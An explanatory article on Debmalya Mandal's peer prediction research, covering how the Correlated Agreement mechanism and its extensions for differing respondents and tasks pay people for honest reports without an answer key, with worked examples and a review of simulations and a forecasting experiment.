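# Debmalya Mandal's research on peer prediction: rewarding honest reports when there is no answer key

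## How to pay for honest answers that cannot be checked

Peer prediction is a way of paying people for judgements that nobody can check. Each person's payment depends on how their report compares with other people's. Debmalya Mandal, a computer scientist at the University of Warwick, co-wrote three studies of the method between 2016 and 2020. The mechanisms that Mandal helped to design build on an earlier one called Correlated Agreement (CA).

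The missing answer key is called ground truth. In *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users*, Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues (2020) mention several tasks that lack it: rating the food at a restaurant, grading another student's essay in an online course, and deciding whether a headline is offensive. Some of these tasks have no correct answer, while for others an expert could supply one. But if an expert grades every essay, there is no need for students to grade them too.

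When nobody checks the answers, respondents may skip the work and write down anything, or do the work and report something other than what they concluded. The theory therefore separates the signal, which is what a respondent privately concludes after doing the work, from the report, which is what the respondent hands in. A payment rule has to make the work worthwhile and make the signal the best thing to report.

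### From agreement to prediction

The simplest rule, output agreement, pays two respondents whenever their reports match. It fails for anyone who expects their own opinion to be rare. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) give an example in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. Half of all products are good and half are bad. A good product gives its buyer a good experience 85 percent of the time, and a bad product does so 45 percent of the time. One buyer's bad experience is only weak evidence against the product, and the next buyer still has a 54 percent chance of a good experience. If the payment is for matching the next report, the disappointed buyer would do better to claim to be satisfied.

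Their remedy is to pay for prediction. Whoever runs the scheme takes the buyer's report, works out how likely it makes each possible report from a second buyer, and scores those probabilities against the second buyer's actual report. The score comes from a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a forecaster does best on average by stating true beliefs. One such rule pays the logarithm of the probability given to what in fact happened. Under it the disappointed buyer expects −0.69 from an honest report and −0.75 from a false one, provided the second buyer is honest. (Adding a constant makes the payments positive without changing the comparison.)

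Whoever runs the scheme must know beforehand how common each kind of product is and how often each kind produces each signal. Miller and colleagues propose estimating these figures from past ratings, which helps only if those ratings were honest.

Collusion is also a problem. Honesty is an equilibrium here, meaning that nobody gains by abandoning it alone, but it is also an equilibrium for everyone to report "good" without trying the product. In the example above, buyers who all do this score −0.34 each, while honest buyers average about −0.63. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that respondents could collude, and point out that payments can be set to sum to zero, so that not everyone can profit. But then respondents average zero whether they are all honest or all collude, and colluding takes less work.

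Other schemes have this problem too. In *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) cite a 2005 result by Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings for two respondents, one task and two possible answers. In that setting, any payment rule that is based only on reports and makes honesty an equilibrium also has an equilibrium that pays more but in which the reports reveal nothing.

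Agreement on a single task cannot distinguish two people who looked carefully from two who both wrote "good" without looking. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) therefore uses several tasks. It pays two respondents for agreeing on a shared task, then subtracts the agreement expected from how often each of them gives each answer on other tasks. If both always write "good", they earn 1 − 1 = 0, and tossing a coin also averages 0. If each judges correctly 80 percent of the time, and "yes" is right for half the tasks, their answers match on 68 percent of shared tasks but on only 50 percent of pairs of different tasks, so honest work earns an average of 0.18 per task. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that no equilibrium pays more than full effort and honesty.

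Their proof covers questions with two answers. With more answers, rewarding exact agreement can encourage dishonest reports. Suppose students grade essays from one to five. A student who would give a one has reason to think a peer is more likely than usual to give a two, so the pair can raise their pay by reporting "one" for both grades. In 325,523 peer assessments of 104 questions from 17 online courses, Shnayder and colleagues found that the condition that makes exact agreement safe to reward held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more.

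### Correlated Agreement, step by step

CA keeps the subtraction and changes what counts as a match. Two reports match if the corresponding signals tend to turn up together, whether or not they are the same signal. The Delta matrix records which signals do. For each pair of signals i and j, its entry is

Δ(i, j) = D(i, j) − D(i)D(j).

Here D(i, j) is the probability that the first respondent receives signal i and the second receives signal j on the same task. D(i) and D(j) are the probabilities of each signal on its own, so their product is the probability of seeing the pair by chance, as on two unrelated tasks. The score matrix has a 1 where Delta is positive and a 0 everywhere else.

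Agarwal and colleagues give an example with two answers, here labelled A and B. The first respondent receives A half the time, and the second receives it 30 percent of the time.

| First signal | Second signal | Same task | By chance | Delta | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.2 | 0.15 | +0.05 | 1 |
| A | B | 0.3 | 0.35 | −0.05 | 0 |
| B | A | 0.1 | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0 |
| B | B | 0.4 | 0.35 | +0.05 | 1 |

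Strictly, these two respondents are too different for CA, which assumes that everyone receives each signal equally often. The payment works the same way regardless:

1. Both respondents do two or more tasks, with at least one in common and at least three between them. They see the tasks in random order.
2. The mechanism picks a shared task as the bonus task. It also picks one penalty task for each respondent, and these two penalty tasks differ from each other and from the bonus task. Respondents do not know which task will play which part.
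3. The mechanism looks up the two reports on the bonus task in the score matrix and adds the entry, 1 or 0.
4. It looks up the first respondent's report on one penalty task together with the second respondent's report on the other, and subtracts that entry.

Both respondents receive the result, and the total is the sum over all bonus tasks.

If both respondents are honest in the example, their reports match with probability 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 on the bonus task and 0.15 + 0.35 = 0.5 across the penalty tasks, so honesty earns an average of 0.1 per bonus task. If both always report B, they gain a point and lose a point every time, for a total of 0. A lazy respondent who always reports B while the other is honest also averages 0, because their reports match 70 percent of the time both on the bonus task and across the penalty tasks.

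On any one bonus task, the honest pair gains a point with probability 0.3, loses one with probability 0.2, and otherwise gets nothing. This margin of 0.1 is small, so an honest respondent needs many bonus tasks before the advantage shows. The designer can multiply all payments by a constant to compensate for effort, but needs a rough idea of how much compensation is enough. In this example, a point must be worth more than ten times the effort a respondent spends per bonus task.

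### Why no other strategy pays more

Shnayder and colleagues call a mechanism informed truthful if no set of strategies, even a coordinated one, pays more on average than everyone reporting honestly, and every uninformed strategy pays strictly less. An uninformed strategy is one whose reports do not depend on the signal.

The proof for CA is short. Let F(i) be what the first respondent reports on receiving i, let G(j) be what the second reports on receiving j, and let S be the score matrix. The average payment per bonus task is

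the sum over all i and j of Δ(i, j) × S(F(i), G(j)).

Every S is 0 or 1, so a pair of strategies only determines which Delta entries are added up. Honest reports give the largest possible total because S(i, j) is 1 precisely where Δ(i, j) is positive, so they add all the positive entries and none of the negative ones. If the first respondent always reports the same answer, S no longer varies with i, and each column of the Delta matrix is multiplied by a single number. Every column sums to zero, because the joint probabilities in it and the products of the separate probabilities both add up to D(j). The payment is therefore zero, while honesty earns a positive amount whenever the two signals are correlated. Randomised strategies are averages of fixed ones, so they cannot beat the best fixed strategy.

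Informed truthfulness allows some other strategies to tie with honest reporting. If "ape" and "monkey" are correlated with the same set of labels, CA treats them as interchangeable, and a respondent who calls every ape a monkey loses nothing. The payments therefore don't encourage respondents to distinguish between the two. Shnayder and colleagues counted overlapping answers of this kind in roughly half of the 104 course questions.

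The version of CA described so far needs the signs of the Delta matrix in advance, though not the sizes of its entries. Shnayder and colleagues give a detail-free version, which learns the signs from the reports. It splits the tasks into two halves and uses the reports on each half to build the score matrix for the other. Respondents who lie to bend the score matrix in their favour can gain at most the estimation error, because no table of ones and zeros pays any strategy more than the correct table pays honesty. Halving that error takes four times as many tasks, and the number of tasks required for a given error grows with the cube of the number of possible answers.

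### What the guarantee assumes

CA needs tasks that look alike in advance, because the penalty tasks can measure chance agreement only if they resemble the bonus task. If some restaurants please nearly everyone and others nearly no one, and diners know which are which, two people can agree about the same restaurant without eating there. Comparing reports across different restaurants will then understate how easy it is to agree. Mandal's mechanism for differing tasks, Correlated Agreement-Heterogeneous (CAH), addresses this problem.

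It also requires respondents to be alike, in the sense that one Delta matrix describes every pair. This condition can be relaxed somewhat because the proof uses only the signs of the matrix's entries. A careful grader and a sloppier one can share a score matrix if their signals are correlated in the same directions. A contrarian who sees good essays as bad and bad ones as good cannot share it with them. Agarwal and colleagues' mechanism, Correlated Agreement for Heterogeneous Agents (CAHU), is for populations that include such people.

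The model assumes that a respondent either does the work and receives a signal or does none and learns nothing about the task. It leaves out quick skimming, which is probably the most common way of grading an essay badly.

The assumption I would expect to fail first in practice is that reports depend only on the respondent's own signal about the intended question.

Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge that students could grade essays by length. If half the essays run past a thousand words and everyone reports "good" for those and "bad" for the rest, reports match on every bonus task and on half of the penalty pairs. This earns 0.5 per bonus task, five times what honesty earns in the example above, for less work. The proof does not rule this out, because it compares only strategies that start from the intended signal. Honesty earns more only where the intended signal produces more correlation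 than any shortcut does. The model also assumes respondents care only about the payment, so it does not cover the restaurant owner's friends.

### Mandal's part in the work

Victor Shnayder, Arpit Agarwal, Rafael Frongillo and David Parkes devised CA in a paper that Mandal did not co-write. Parkes supervised Mandal's doctorate in computer science at Harvard and co-wrote all three of the peer prediction studies. The study of differing tasks, also co-written with Leifer, Pickard and Shnayder, appeared at a workshop in 2016. The study of differing respondents, co-written with Agarwal and Nisarg Shah, appeared at a conference in 2017 and in a journal in March 2020. Mandal worked on the live experiment with forecasters, also from 2020, with Goran Radanovic, who was Mandal's mentor at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems. Mandal held postdoctoral posts there and at Columbia University.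 Mandal is now an assistant professor at Warwick, and their research interests include fairness, reinforcement learning and the alignment of large AI systems.

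## What the proofs establish for differing respondents and differing tasks

CAHU relaxes CA's assumption that respondents are alike, and CAH relaxes its assumption that tasks are alike.

### What reports alone cannot reveal

Suppose one grader is accurate and another is a contrarian. If the accurate grader swaps the two labels on every essay, the reports follow the same pattern as the contrarian's honest reports, and vice versa. A payment rule based only on reports therefore cannot pay both graders strictly more for honesty than for swapping.

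Radanovic and Faltings (2015), in *Incentives for Subjective Evaluations with Private Beliefs*, prove that no mechanism that collects only respondents' signals can make honesty strictly the best choice for everyone when respondents judge differently and may believe anything about how others judge. Their proof sketch compares a respondent who thinks everyone else sees tasks the same way with one who thinks everyone else swaps two of the answers. Their setting already includes many similar tasks, so collecting more reports is not enough to avoid the result.

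Agarwal and colleagues use the reports to learn how respondents' judgements are related, and they settle for a weaker guarantee, under which lying may earn as much as honesty or slightly more. CAHU treats a grader who swaps the labels on every essay as a contrarian and pays them about as much as an honest grader. Radanovic and Faltings allow a similar tie in their own mechanism, which asks respondents to predict each other's reports as well as give their own. They expect respondents to be honest in practice because using any other labelling would take coordination.

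### Why CAHU sorts respondents into clusters

If the designer knew the Delta matrix for every pair of respondents, they could extend CA simply by giving each pair its own score matrix. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this version is informed truthful, with no gain from lying.

The difficulty is learning the matrices. A course with 1,000 students has 499,500 pairs, and estimating a pair's matrix takes many essays that both students have graded. Agarwal and colleagues put the number of reports needed at the square of the number of respondents. (If everyone grades the same essays, each new report serves all pairs at once and the total grows far more slowly, but then the course gets very few essays graded.)

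CAHU instead sorts respondents into clusters and learns one Delta matrix for each pair of clusters, plus one within each cluster. Ten clusters need 55 matrices, however many respondents there are. The number of reports needed for the sorting grows in proportion to the number of respondents.

The Delta matrix for two clusters is the average of the Delta matrices for all pairs with one member in each. The score matrix has a 1 wherever that average is positive, and payment works as in CA, with a randomly chosen peer for each bonus task. In a course, one cluster might grade accurately, another might use only the grades A and E, and a third might be contrarian. A student who uses only the extremes could earn a point for an A when the peer is an accurate grader who gave a B or a contrarian who gave an E. All the scores would be computed at the end of the semester, once there were enough reports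 to learn from.

### Four respondents in two camps

The paper illustrates clustering with four respondents and two possible answers. Respondents p and q tend to agree with each other, as do r and s, but the two pairs tend to disagree. The table gives the Delta entry for each of the two ways two reports can match. The entries for differing reports have the same size and the opposite sign.

| Pairs | Delta for a match | Cluster average | Honest pay under CAHU | Honest pay if only matches score |
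|---|---|---|---|---|
| p–q, r–s | +0.15 | +0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| p–r, q–s | −0.15 | −0.10 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| p–s, q–r | −0.05 | −0.10 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

The clustering error measures how badly the cluster matrices fit the individual pairs. For each pair, the gaps between its own Delta entries and the cluster's are added up, and the error is the largest of these totals. Here the worst pairs are off by 0.05 in each of four entries, so the error is 0.2.

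Agarwal and colleagues don't calculate the payments in the last two columns, but they follow from the matrices. Respondent p is equally likely to be paired with q, r or s, so p earns an average of 0.7/3, or about 0.233, per bonus task by reporting honestly. If only matching reports scored, p would earn about −0.033 by reporting honestly, 0 by always giving the same answer, and about +0.033 by swapping the two answers. The same is true of the other three respondents.

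Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule for two answers rewards matches in this way. Agarwal and colleagues expect it to work despite most realistic differences between respondents, because two people's yes-or-no answers usually correlate positively. It fails here because most of each respondent's peers belong to the other camp.

### How much a lie can gain

CAHU has a second source of error, because it must estimate the cluster matrices from a limited number of reports. This learning error is the largest total gap between an estimated cluster matrix and the true one. By the main theorem, if respondents switch from universal honesty to any other set of strategies, even a coordinated one, no respondent's payment can rise by more than the clustering error plus the learning error.

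An uninformed strategy earns zero on average, as in CA. The theorem guarantees that honesty earns more than this if every respondent's honest payment, calculated with the correct matrix for each pair, exceeds the sum of the clustering and learning errors. In the example, the honest payment is 0.233 and the clustering error is 0.2, so the guarantee holds if the learning error is below 0.033.

As in the proof for CA, no strategy can earn more with a given peer than the sum of the positive entries in the pair's Delta matrix, and honest reporting earns exactly that when the score matrix has every sign right. If the estimated cluster matrix has the wrong sign for an entry, the true value and the estimate lie on opposite sides of zero, so the true value is no larger in absolute value than the gap between them. Adding up these gaps shows that honest reporting falls short of the maximum by at most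 the two errors combined.

This bound can overstate the gain from lying, because only wrong signs make such a gain possible. The clusters in the example get every sign right, so with perfect learning nobody gains by lying, although the theorem allows a gain of up to 0.2.

Respondents cannot get past the bound by lying to distort the score matrix, for the same reason as in the detail-free version of CA.

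### What respondents must not know

The guarantee requires the designer to assign tasks so that, from each respondent's point of view, every other respondent is equally likely to be the peer they are scored against. If respondents of one type could tell that they would mostly be scored against each other, they could agree on a strategy that earns them more than honest reporting.

Respondents may coordinate before they receive their tasks, but afterwards they must not be able to coordinate their reports task by task. If everyone says "yes" on odd-numbered tasks and "no" on even-numbered ones, their reports correlate more strongly than honest reports would. Agarwal and colleagues suggest anonymising essays so that students would struggle to work out which ones they have in common, but students can still find out by showing each other the text.

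The theorem also assumes, as CA does, that a report depends only on the signal for that task. Zhang and Schoenebeck (2023), in *Multitask Peer Prediction With Task-dependent Strategies*, point out that people taking multiple-choice tests avoid giving the same letter many times in a row, and that graders compare essays with one another. They used a computer search to find cases with three possible answers in which CA's scoring, which CAHU also uses, pays a respondent more for using the signals from two tasks together than for honesty, even when the peer is honest.

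Their fix calculates the penalty by comparing the peer's report on a task that only the peer has done with the respondent's report on the bonus task. This makes honesty a best reply to honest peers again, without needing more tasks than CA. Zhang and Schoenebeck had to design a new scoring rule to exclude coordinated strategies of this kind as well.

### Learning the clusters and their matrices

CAHU's sorting algorithm considers respondents one at a time. To decide whether a newcomer belongs in a cluster, it picks an existing member and a third person who shares many tasks with both. It estimates one Delta matrix between the third person and the member, and another between the third person and the newcomer. If the two matrices are close enough, the newcomer joins the cluster. If the newcomer doesn't fit any existing cluster, the algorithm starts a new one.

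With enough shared tasks, this very probably recovers the right clusters, provided that the population divides into separate groups. Members of the same cluster must relate to every third person in nearly the same way, and members of different clusters in clearly different ways. The four respondents meet this condition, with distances of 0.4 within the camps and at least 0.8 between them, but a population whose tastes vary gradually would not.

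The designer can secure the overlap by having two reference respondents do every task in a pool while everyone else does a random selection from it. Each of the other respondents then shares all of their tasks with a reference respondent. Only the reference respondents have an unusually heavy workload.

Agarwal and colleagues offer two ways to estimate the cluster matrices once the clusters are known. Direct estimation picks one representative from each cluster and counts how often each pair of answers occurs on the tasks that two representatives share. It requires no model of how the signals are generated, and the number of shared tasks required grows with the square of the number of possible answers. But a representative can differ from the cluster's average. If p and r represent their clusters, the estimate for matching reports converges to −0.15 instead of −0.10, however many tasks they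 do. The bound on the learning error therefore cannot fall below a level set by the clustering.

The alternative uses a model that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. Each task has a hidden true state, such as the grade an essay deserves, and each respondent has a confusion matrix that gives the probability of each signal in each state. Given the state, respondents' signals are independent. The probability that members of two clusters receive signals i and j on the same task is then

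D(i, j) = the sum over all states k of π(k) × C(k, i) × C′(k, j).

Here π(k) is the frequency of state k, and C and C′ are the average confusion matrices of the two clusters. Subtracting the probability that the same pair would occur by chance gives the Delta matrix.

Because nobody observes the states, the algorithm has to infer the confusion matrices from the reports. It takes three clusters at a time and tabulates how often each combination of three reports occurs on the same task. Tensor decomposition then splits this three-way table into one component for each hidden state, and the components give the confusion matrices.

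This route has no floor, because more data can make the estimates as accurate as the designer likes. Members of a cluster can also do different tasks, since their reports all contribute to the same average. However, the number of tasks the proof requires grows with the seventh power of the number of possible answers. Going from two possible answers to five multiplies it by about 610, compared with about 6 for direct estimation. These task counts are sufficient, but a real application might need far fewer.

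The Dawid-Skene approach also has trouble with contrarians. To match components to states, the algorithm assumes that the average member of each cluster gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. Agarwal and colleagues say that this usually holds because a cluster averages over many people, but it does not hold for a cluster of contrarians, one of their own examples. The algorithm would mistake such a cluster for an accurate one, and the resulting score matrix would penalise its honest members whenever they were paired with an accurate grader. Direct estimation avoids this mistake.

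A later mechanism, from Yuqing Kong's *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019), needs no learning stage. It bases payment on the determinant of a table of two respondents' reports, a single number that reflects how strongly the reports are related. Honesty is a best choice whatever the other respondent does, and it is enough to have twice as many tasks as possible answers, so ten essays suffice for five grades. But the determinant is zero if any row of the table is empty, so a grader who uses only A and E out of five grades would always earn nothing, whereas CAHU can pay such a grader. Payments based on so few tasks are also noisy, and *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) studies how quickly the noise falls with more tasks.

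### When the tasks differ

A mapping service might ask whether a restaurant is noisy, whether it serves wine and whether a wheelchair user can get in. The usual answers differ, which distorts CA's measure of chance agreement. In *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks*, Mandal, Leifer and colleagues (2016) show this with three yes-or-no tasks.

| Task | Both receive "yes" | One "yes", one "no" | Both receive "no" |
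|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.16 |

Suppose that CA uses each task's own Delta matrix. When task 1 is the bonus task, matching reports score. Honest reports match 56 percent of the time on task 1 but 58.2 percent across tasks 2 and 3, because "yes" is so common on task 2, so an honest respondent loses about 0.02. Averaged over the three possible bonus tasks, honest reporting earns −0.078. A respondent who always says "no" earns 0.147 when paired with a peer who answers carefully and honestly.

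CAH corrects the measure of chance. For bonus task b, its Delta matrix is

Δ_b(i, j) = P_b(i, j) − the average of P_t(i) × P_u(j) over all pairs of different tasks t and u other than b.

P_b(i, j) is the probability that the respondents receive signals i and j on task b, and P_t(i) is the probability of signal i on task t. The comparison is now between the bonus task and the tasks that can supply the penalty. Two yeses are rarer on task 1 than across tasks 2 and 3, so when task 1 is the bonus task, every pair of reports scores except two yeses. When task 2 is the bonus task, only two yeses score. Honesty now earns an average of 0.186, while with an honest peer, always saying "yes" earns 0.147 and always saying "no" earns 0.

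Mandal and colleagues prove that CAH is informed truthful if every task's Delta matrix is symmetric and has no zero entries. Symmetry follows from the assumption that respondents are interchangeable. As in CA, honest respondents collect all the positive entries and none of the negative ones. But the columns no longer have to sum to zero, so a respondent who always gives the same answer can earn something from a column with a positive sum.

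The two conditions ensure that at least one column has both positive and negative entries, which makes honesty strictly better. If no column had both, some column j would be entirely positive and some column k entirely negative. The entry in row k, column j would then be positive and the entry in row j, column k negative, so the matrix would not be symmetric.

"Strictly better" can still mean only slightly better. In the example, someone who always says "yes" without looking earns 79 percent of what an honest respondent earns, so doing the work adds only 0.039 per bonus task.

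A more serious limitation is that the theorem covers only respondents who use the same strategy for every task. Under CA's assumptions, this restriction does not weaken the result when tasks are alike. Mandal and colleagues acknowledge that it may matter when tasks differ, and leave the question for later work.

In the paper's own example, respondents can gain by choosing answers according to the type of question. Suppose a respondent says "yes" on task 2 and "no" on tasks 1 and 3 without looking at any of them. Under CAH's payment rule, this respondent earns about 0.487 against an honest peer, more than two and a half times what an honest respondent earns. If both respondents do this, each earns 0.333. Honesty is therefore not an equilibrium when people can choose answers by question type, and anyone using a mapping service can do so by reading the question. CAH corrects CA's faulty comparison,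 but it does not stop people from exploiting what they already know about the questions.

The learned version, CAHR, estimates each task's probabilities from the reports. With n possible answers and m tasks, the theorem asks for a number of respondents per task proportional to

(n/ε²) × log(m/δ).

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, no set of strategies that the theorem covers gains more than ε over honesty. Halving ε takes four times as many respondents, while adding tasks makes little difference. If 100 tasks are of the same type, each needs only about a tenth as many respondents. The calculation treats every pair of respondents on a task as an independent sample, although each person appears in many pairs, so the number of respondents needed may be higher.

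Mandal and colleagues also give a variant for questions whose answers are linked, such as whether a restaurant serves alcohol and whether it serves wine. This variant replaces the products in the formula with the actual probability of each pair of signals across two tasks.

Neither CAHU nor CAH handles differing respondents and differing tasks together. CAHU assumes that tasks look alike in advance, and CAH assumes that respondents are interchangeable. Mandal and colleagues call a mechanism that handles both one of the most important directions for future work. Simply combining the two would require a matrix for every pair of clusters on every type of task, or 5,500 matrices for ten clusters and a hundred types of task. It would also need a new proof that honest work beats uninformed answers, because the matrix for two different clusters is generally not symmetric.

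## What simulations and a live experiment found

CAHU's guarantee means little if real respondents fit their clusters badly. Agarwal and colleagues tested the fit by calculating how much online workers in eight existing datasets could have gained by lying.

### Sorting real workers into clusters

The datasets have 10 to 766 workers and two to four possible answers. Workers judged, for example, the mood of tweets or whether the waterbird in a photograph was a duck. Agarwal and colleagues used the correct answers included in each dataset to build a confusion matrix for every worker, then grouped workers with similar matrices.

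They then calculated how much an honest worker would lose because the cluster's score matrix had the wrong sign for some of that worker's pairings. If the mechanism knew the cluster matrices exactly, no worker could gain more than this loss by lying. When the number of clusters was 15 percent of the number of workers, the average loss was less than 20 percent of a worker's expected pay and less than 5 percent of the maximum pay. A typical worker who earned 0.2 points per bonus task by reporting honestly could therefore gain at most 0.04 by lying.

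With the number of clusters set at 15 percent of the number of workers, the 766 workers would form about 115 clusters, which need 6,670 Delta matrices. That is far fewer than the 292,995 needed for separate pairs, but far more than the 55 needed for ten clusters. Agarwal and colleagues found that crowd size made little difference when the number of clusters was a fixed percentage of the crowd. This suggests that larger crowds need more clusters, and that real workers do not divide neatly into a few types such as "accurate" and "contrarian".

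A few workers may also have had much more to gain than the average, probably those who fit their clusters worst. The theorem bounds the gain for every respondent, but these averages do not show the largest gain.

The test left out the hardest parts of running CAHU. Agarwal and colleagues used the answer key to build the confusion matrices and a standard clustering program to group them, so they did not test whether CAHU can sort people from their reports alone. They also did not measure the learning error, because few workers in these datasets had done the same tasks. They argue that enough data would make this error negligible, but it is not known how much data that takes in practice.

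Because there were too few shared tasks, they also had to calculate each pair's Delta matrix from the Dawid-Skene model, which treats workers' mistakes as independent. But many workers can make the same mistake for the same reason, such as when a duck looks like a goose. None of these workers were paid through CAHU, so the data cannot show how people behave when they are.

### Questions about restaurants and bars

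For CAH, Mandal and colleagues used answers from an unnamed maps platform. Its users answered "yes", "no" or "not sure" to questions about places and earned a point for each contribution, right or wrong. The researchers dropped the "not sure" answers and treated the rest as honest signals, although some users may have guessed.

The data covered 51 regions and four types of business, making 204 groups with an average of 102 questions each. Counting each question in each group separately gives about 20,885 types of task. In the simulation, CAH drew its penalty tasks from other questions in the same group.

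Mandal and colleagues compared CAH with two rules that use no penalty tasks and pay more for matching on a rare answer. One, the Robust Peer Truth Serum, pays in inverse proportion to how common the answer is. The other, proposed by Vijay Kamble and co-authors in 2015, divides the payment by the square root of the probability that two respondents both give that answer.

Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca (2016) illustrate the first rule in *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum* with 40 answers. Half are *a*, 30 percent are *b*, and *c* and *d* are 10 percent each. A match earns one divided by the answer's frequency, minus one, and a mismatch loses one point. A match on *a* earns 1 point and a match on *c* earns 9. On tasks where *a* is correct, 75 percent of the answers are *a* and 10 percent are *c*. A worker who finds that the answer is *a* can expect 0.75/0.5 −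 1 = 0.5 points from reporting it, but 0.1/0.1 − 1 = 0 from reporting *c*. Any answer chosen without looking at the task also averages 0.

Under this rule, honesty is a respondent's best reply to honest peers if the respondent's own answer raises the probability that a peer gives the same answer by a larger factor than it raises the probability of any other answer. Radanovic and colleagues call this the self-predicting condition.

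Mandal and colleagues simulated three ways of answering without looking: always saying "yes", always saying "no", and tossing a coin. They assumed that 80 percent of respondents were honest and the rest all used one of these strategies, then tested whether an individual would earn more by being honest or by using that strategy. Under CAH, honesty paid more on average in all 204 groups, and it still did when they varied the share of honest respondents. CAHR, the version that learns from reports, did equally well. Tossing a coin could pay more than honesty under both Kamble's rule and the truth serum, and always saying "no" could also pay more under the truth serum.

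To test coordinated deviation, they compared the deviators' pay with what respondents earn when everyone is honest. Under CAH, deviators never earned more than this, whatever their share of the population. Under both rival rules, deviators who answered by coin toss could earn more when they made up an intermediate share of the population, but those who always gave the same answer earned much less than honest respondents.

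The truth serum's failure is puzzling because the pattern was similar when Mandal and colleagues kept only the questions that meet the self-predicting condition. On those questions, coin tossing should pay less than honesty if the rule takes its frequencies from the actual reports. It can pay more if the frequencies stay fixed at their honest values. Suppose that 20 percent of honest answers are "no". If a fifth of respondents start tossing coins, that share rises to 26 percent, but a match on "no" still pays as if it were 20 percent. Mandal and colleagues do not explain the result, so it is weak evidence against the truth serum.

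The simulation shows CAH's success only against the strategies it included. It left out choosing answers by question type, which beats honest reporting in the paper's three-task example. Participants would have many opportunities to do this on a platform with about a hundred questions per group.

Mandal and colleagues also found that CAH tends to pay honest respondents less for subjective questions, such as whether a restaurant is noisy, than for factual ones, such as whether a café has free Wi-Fi. CAH pays for agreement beyond chance, and two people who have visited the same restaurant may disagree about the noise. Respondents who can choose their questions would have reason to avoid the subjective ones, so a platform that wants opinions may have to pay more for them.

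### A week of forecasting

A forecast can eventually be checked against what happened, but that may take months. Peer prediction could give forecasters feedback in the meantime. Mandal, Radanović and Parkes tested this in October 2018 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and reported the results in *The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting* (2020). They analysed data from 891 workers, who gave probabilities for 18 events and could revise them for seven days. The events included Bitcoin trading above $6,500 on the last day and D.C. United winning a soccer match.

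The experiment used the Brier score, a proper scoring rule. For a forecast probability f, the version used here gives a score of 1 − (1 − f)² if the event happens and 1 − f² if it does not. Someone who believes an event is 80 percent likely expects a score of 0.84 from reporting 80 percent, but only 0.80 from reporting 100 percent. Workers received a score for every day of the week, and a forecast stayed in force until they changed it.

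To use CA with probabilities, the researchers divided the range from 0 to 1 into ten bins and treated each bin as a possible answer. They computed the score matrix from forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, an earlier forecasting tournament. Each worker's score on a question was an average over comparisons with 100 other users, which made the score less noisy.

CA assumes that tasks look alike in advance. The experiment used it for questions on topics as different as Bitcoin and soccer, the kind of setting for which Mandal had helped design CAH.

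The researchers compared four schemes:

- The plain scoring rule paid workers by Brier score at the end of the week and sent them a daily reminder to update.
- Peer prediction paid them every day by their CA score.
- Rank feedback paid by Brier score at the end, and told workers each day which quarter of the group their CA score put them in.
- The combined scheme paid both ways, with half as much money riding on each score.

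All four paid an average of 4 cents per question per day, or about $5 for the full week.

Both schemes with daily payments clearly increased engagement. Workers under them updated their forecasts and returned to the site more often than workers under the plain scoring rule, and they changed their forecasts by larger amounts. But no group received a daily payment unrelated to other people's forecasts, so the effect may come from being paid daily rather than from peer prediction.

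Greater engagement did not come with more accurate forecasts. The table shows the average Brier score of workers' final forecasts, with its 95 percent confidence interval, and the scores of two pooled forecasts.

| Scheme | Workers | Mean final score | Simple average of forecasts | Pool of frequent updaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain scoring rule | 207 | 0.725 (0.713–0.736) | 0.804 | 0.872 |
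| Peer prediction | 220 | 0.720 (0.709–0.731) | 0.799 | 0.834 |
| Rank feedback | 238 | 0.726 (0.715–0.737) | 0.805 | 0.891 |
| Combined | 226 | 0.717 (0.706–0.728) | 0.790 | 0.851 |

The last column uses the 75 workers in each group who made the most updates. It averages the logarithms of their odds, giving more weight to those with more updates. It then moves the result away from 50 percent, so that 70 percent becomes about 84 percent.

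The four means do not differ significantly. A test of the whole distribution of scores did find a difference (p = 0.0075), but the paper is inconsistent about which scheme differs from the other three. In the text it is the combined scheme, but in the caption of the table of means it is rank feedback. The text is probably right, since the combined scheme also stands out when Mandal and colleagues look separately at hard questions and at questions on which news kept arriving.

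Someone who answered 50 percent to every question would score 0.75, more than the average worker scored under any of the schemes. But even the simple average of the workers' forecasts scored about 0.8, so *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of the field, goes too far in concluding that the workers had no foresight at all. The review also objects that the mechanism scored workers against tournament forecasters, who already had reason to be honest because they were scored with a proper scoring rule. Mandal and colleagues say that only the score matrix and the scaling of payments came from the tournament.

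### The case for rank feedback

Mandal and colleagues recommend rank feedback for forecasting platforms. They argue that it matched the plain scoring rule on accuracy while increasing engagement, and that over a longer period the extra engagement would make forecasts more accurate.

The evidence that rank feedback increases engagement is weak. Across all workers, those with rank feedback returned to the site significantly less often than those under the plain scoring rule. Rank feedback did better only among the 75 workers in each group who updated most on the final day. In this subset, workers with rank feedback made more updates and larger changes, but there was no significant difference in how often the two groups returned.

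But this selects people by the behaviour that the comparison is meant to measure. Random assignment made the full groups comparable, but not the most active members of each. The groups also differed in size, so the top 75 were 32 percent of the workers with rank feedback and 36 percent of those under the plain scoring rule. Taking a smaller share from the top raises the average even if the feedback has no effect.

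It is also doubtful that increasing engagement improves accuracy. Mandal and colleagues point to earlier evidence that people who forecast more often tend to be more accurate, but diligence may explain both. In their own experiment, the two schemes that clearly increased engagement had the lowest average scores. On easy questions, paying for peer prediction every day made some of the pooled forecasts significantly worse. Mandal and colleagues suspect that daily payments encouraged people to update forecasts that needed few changes.

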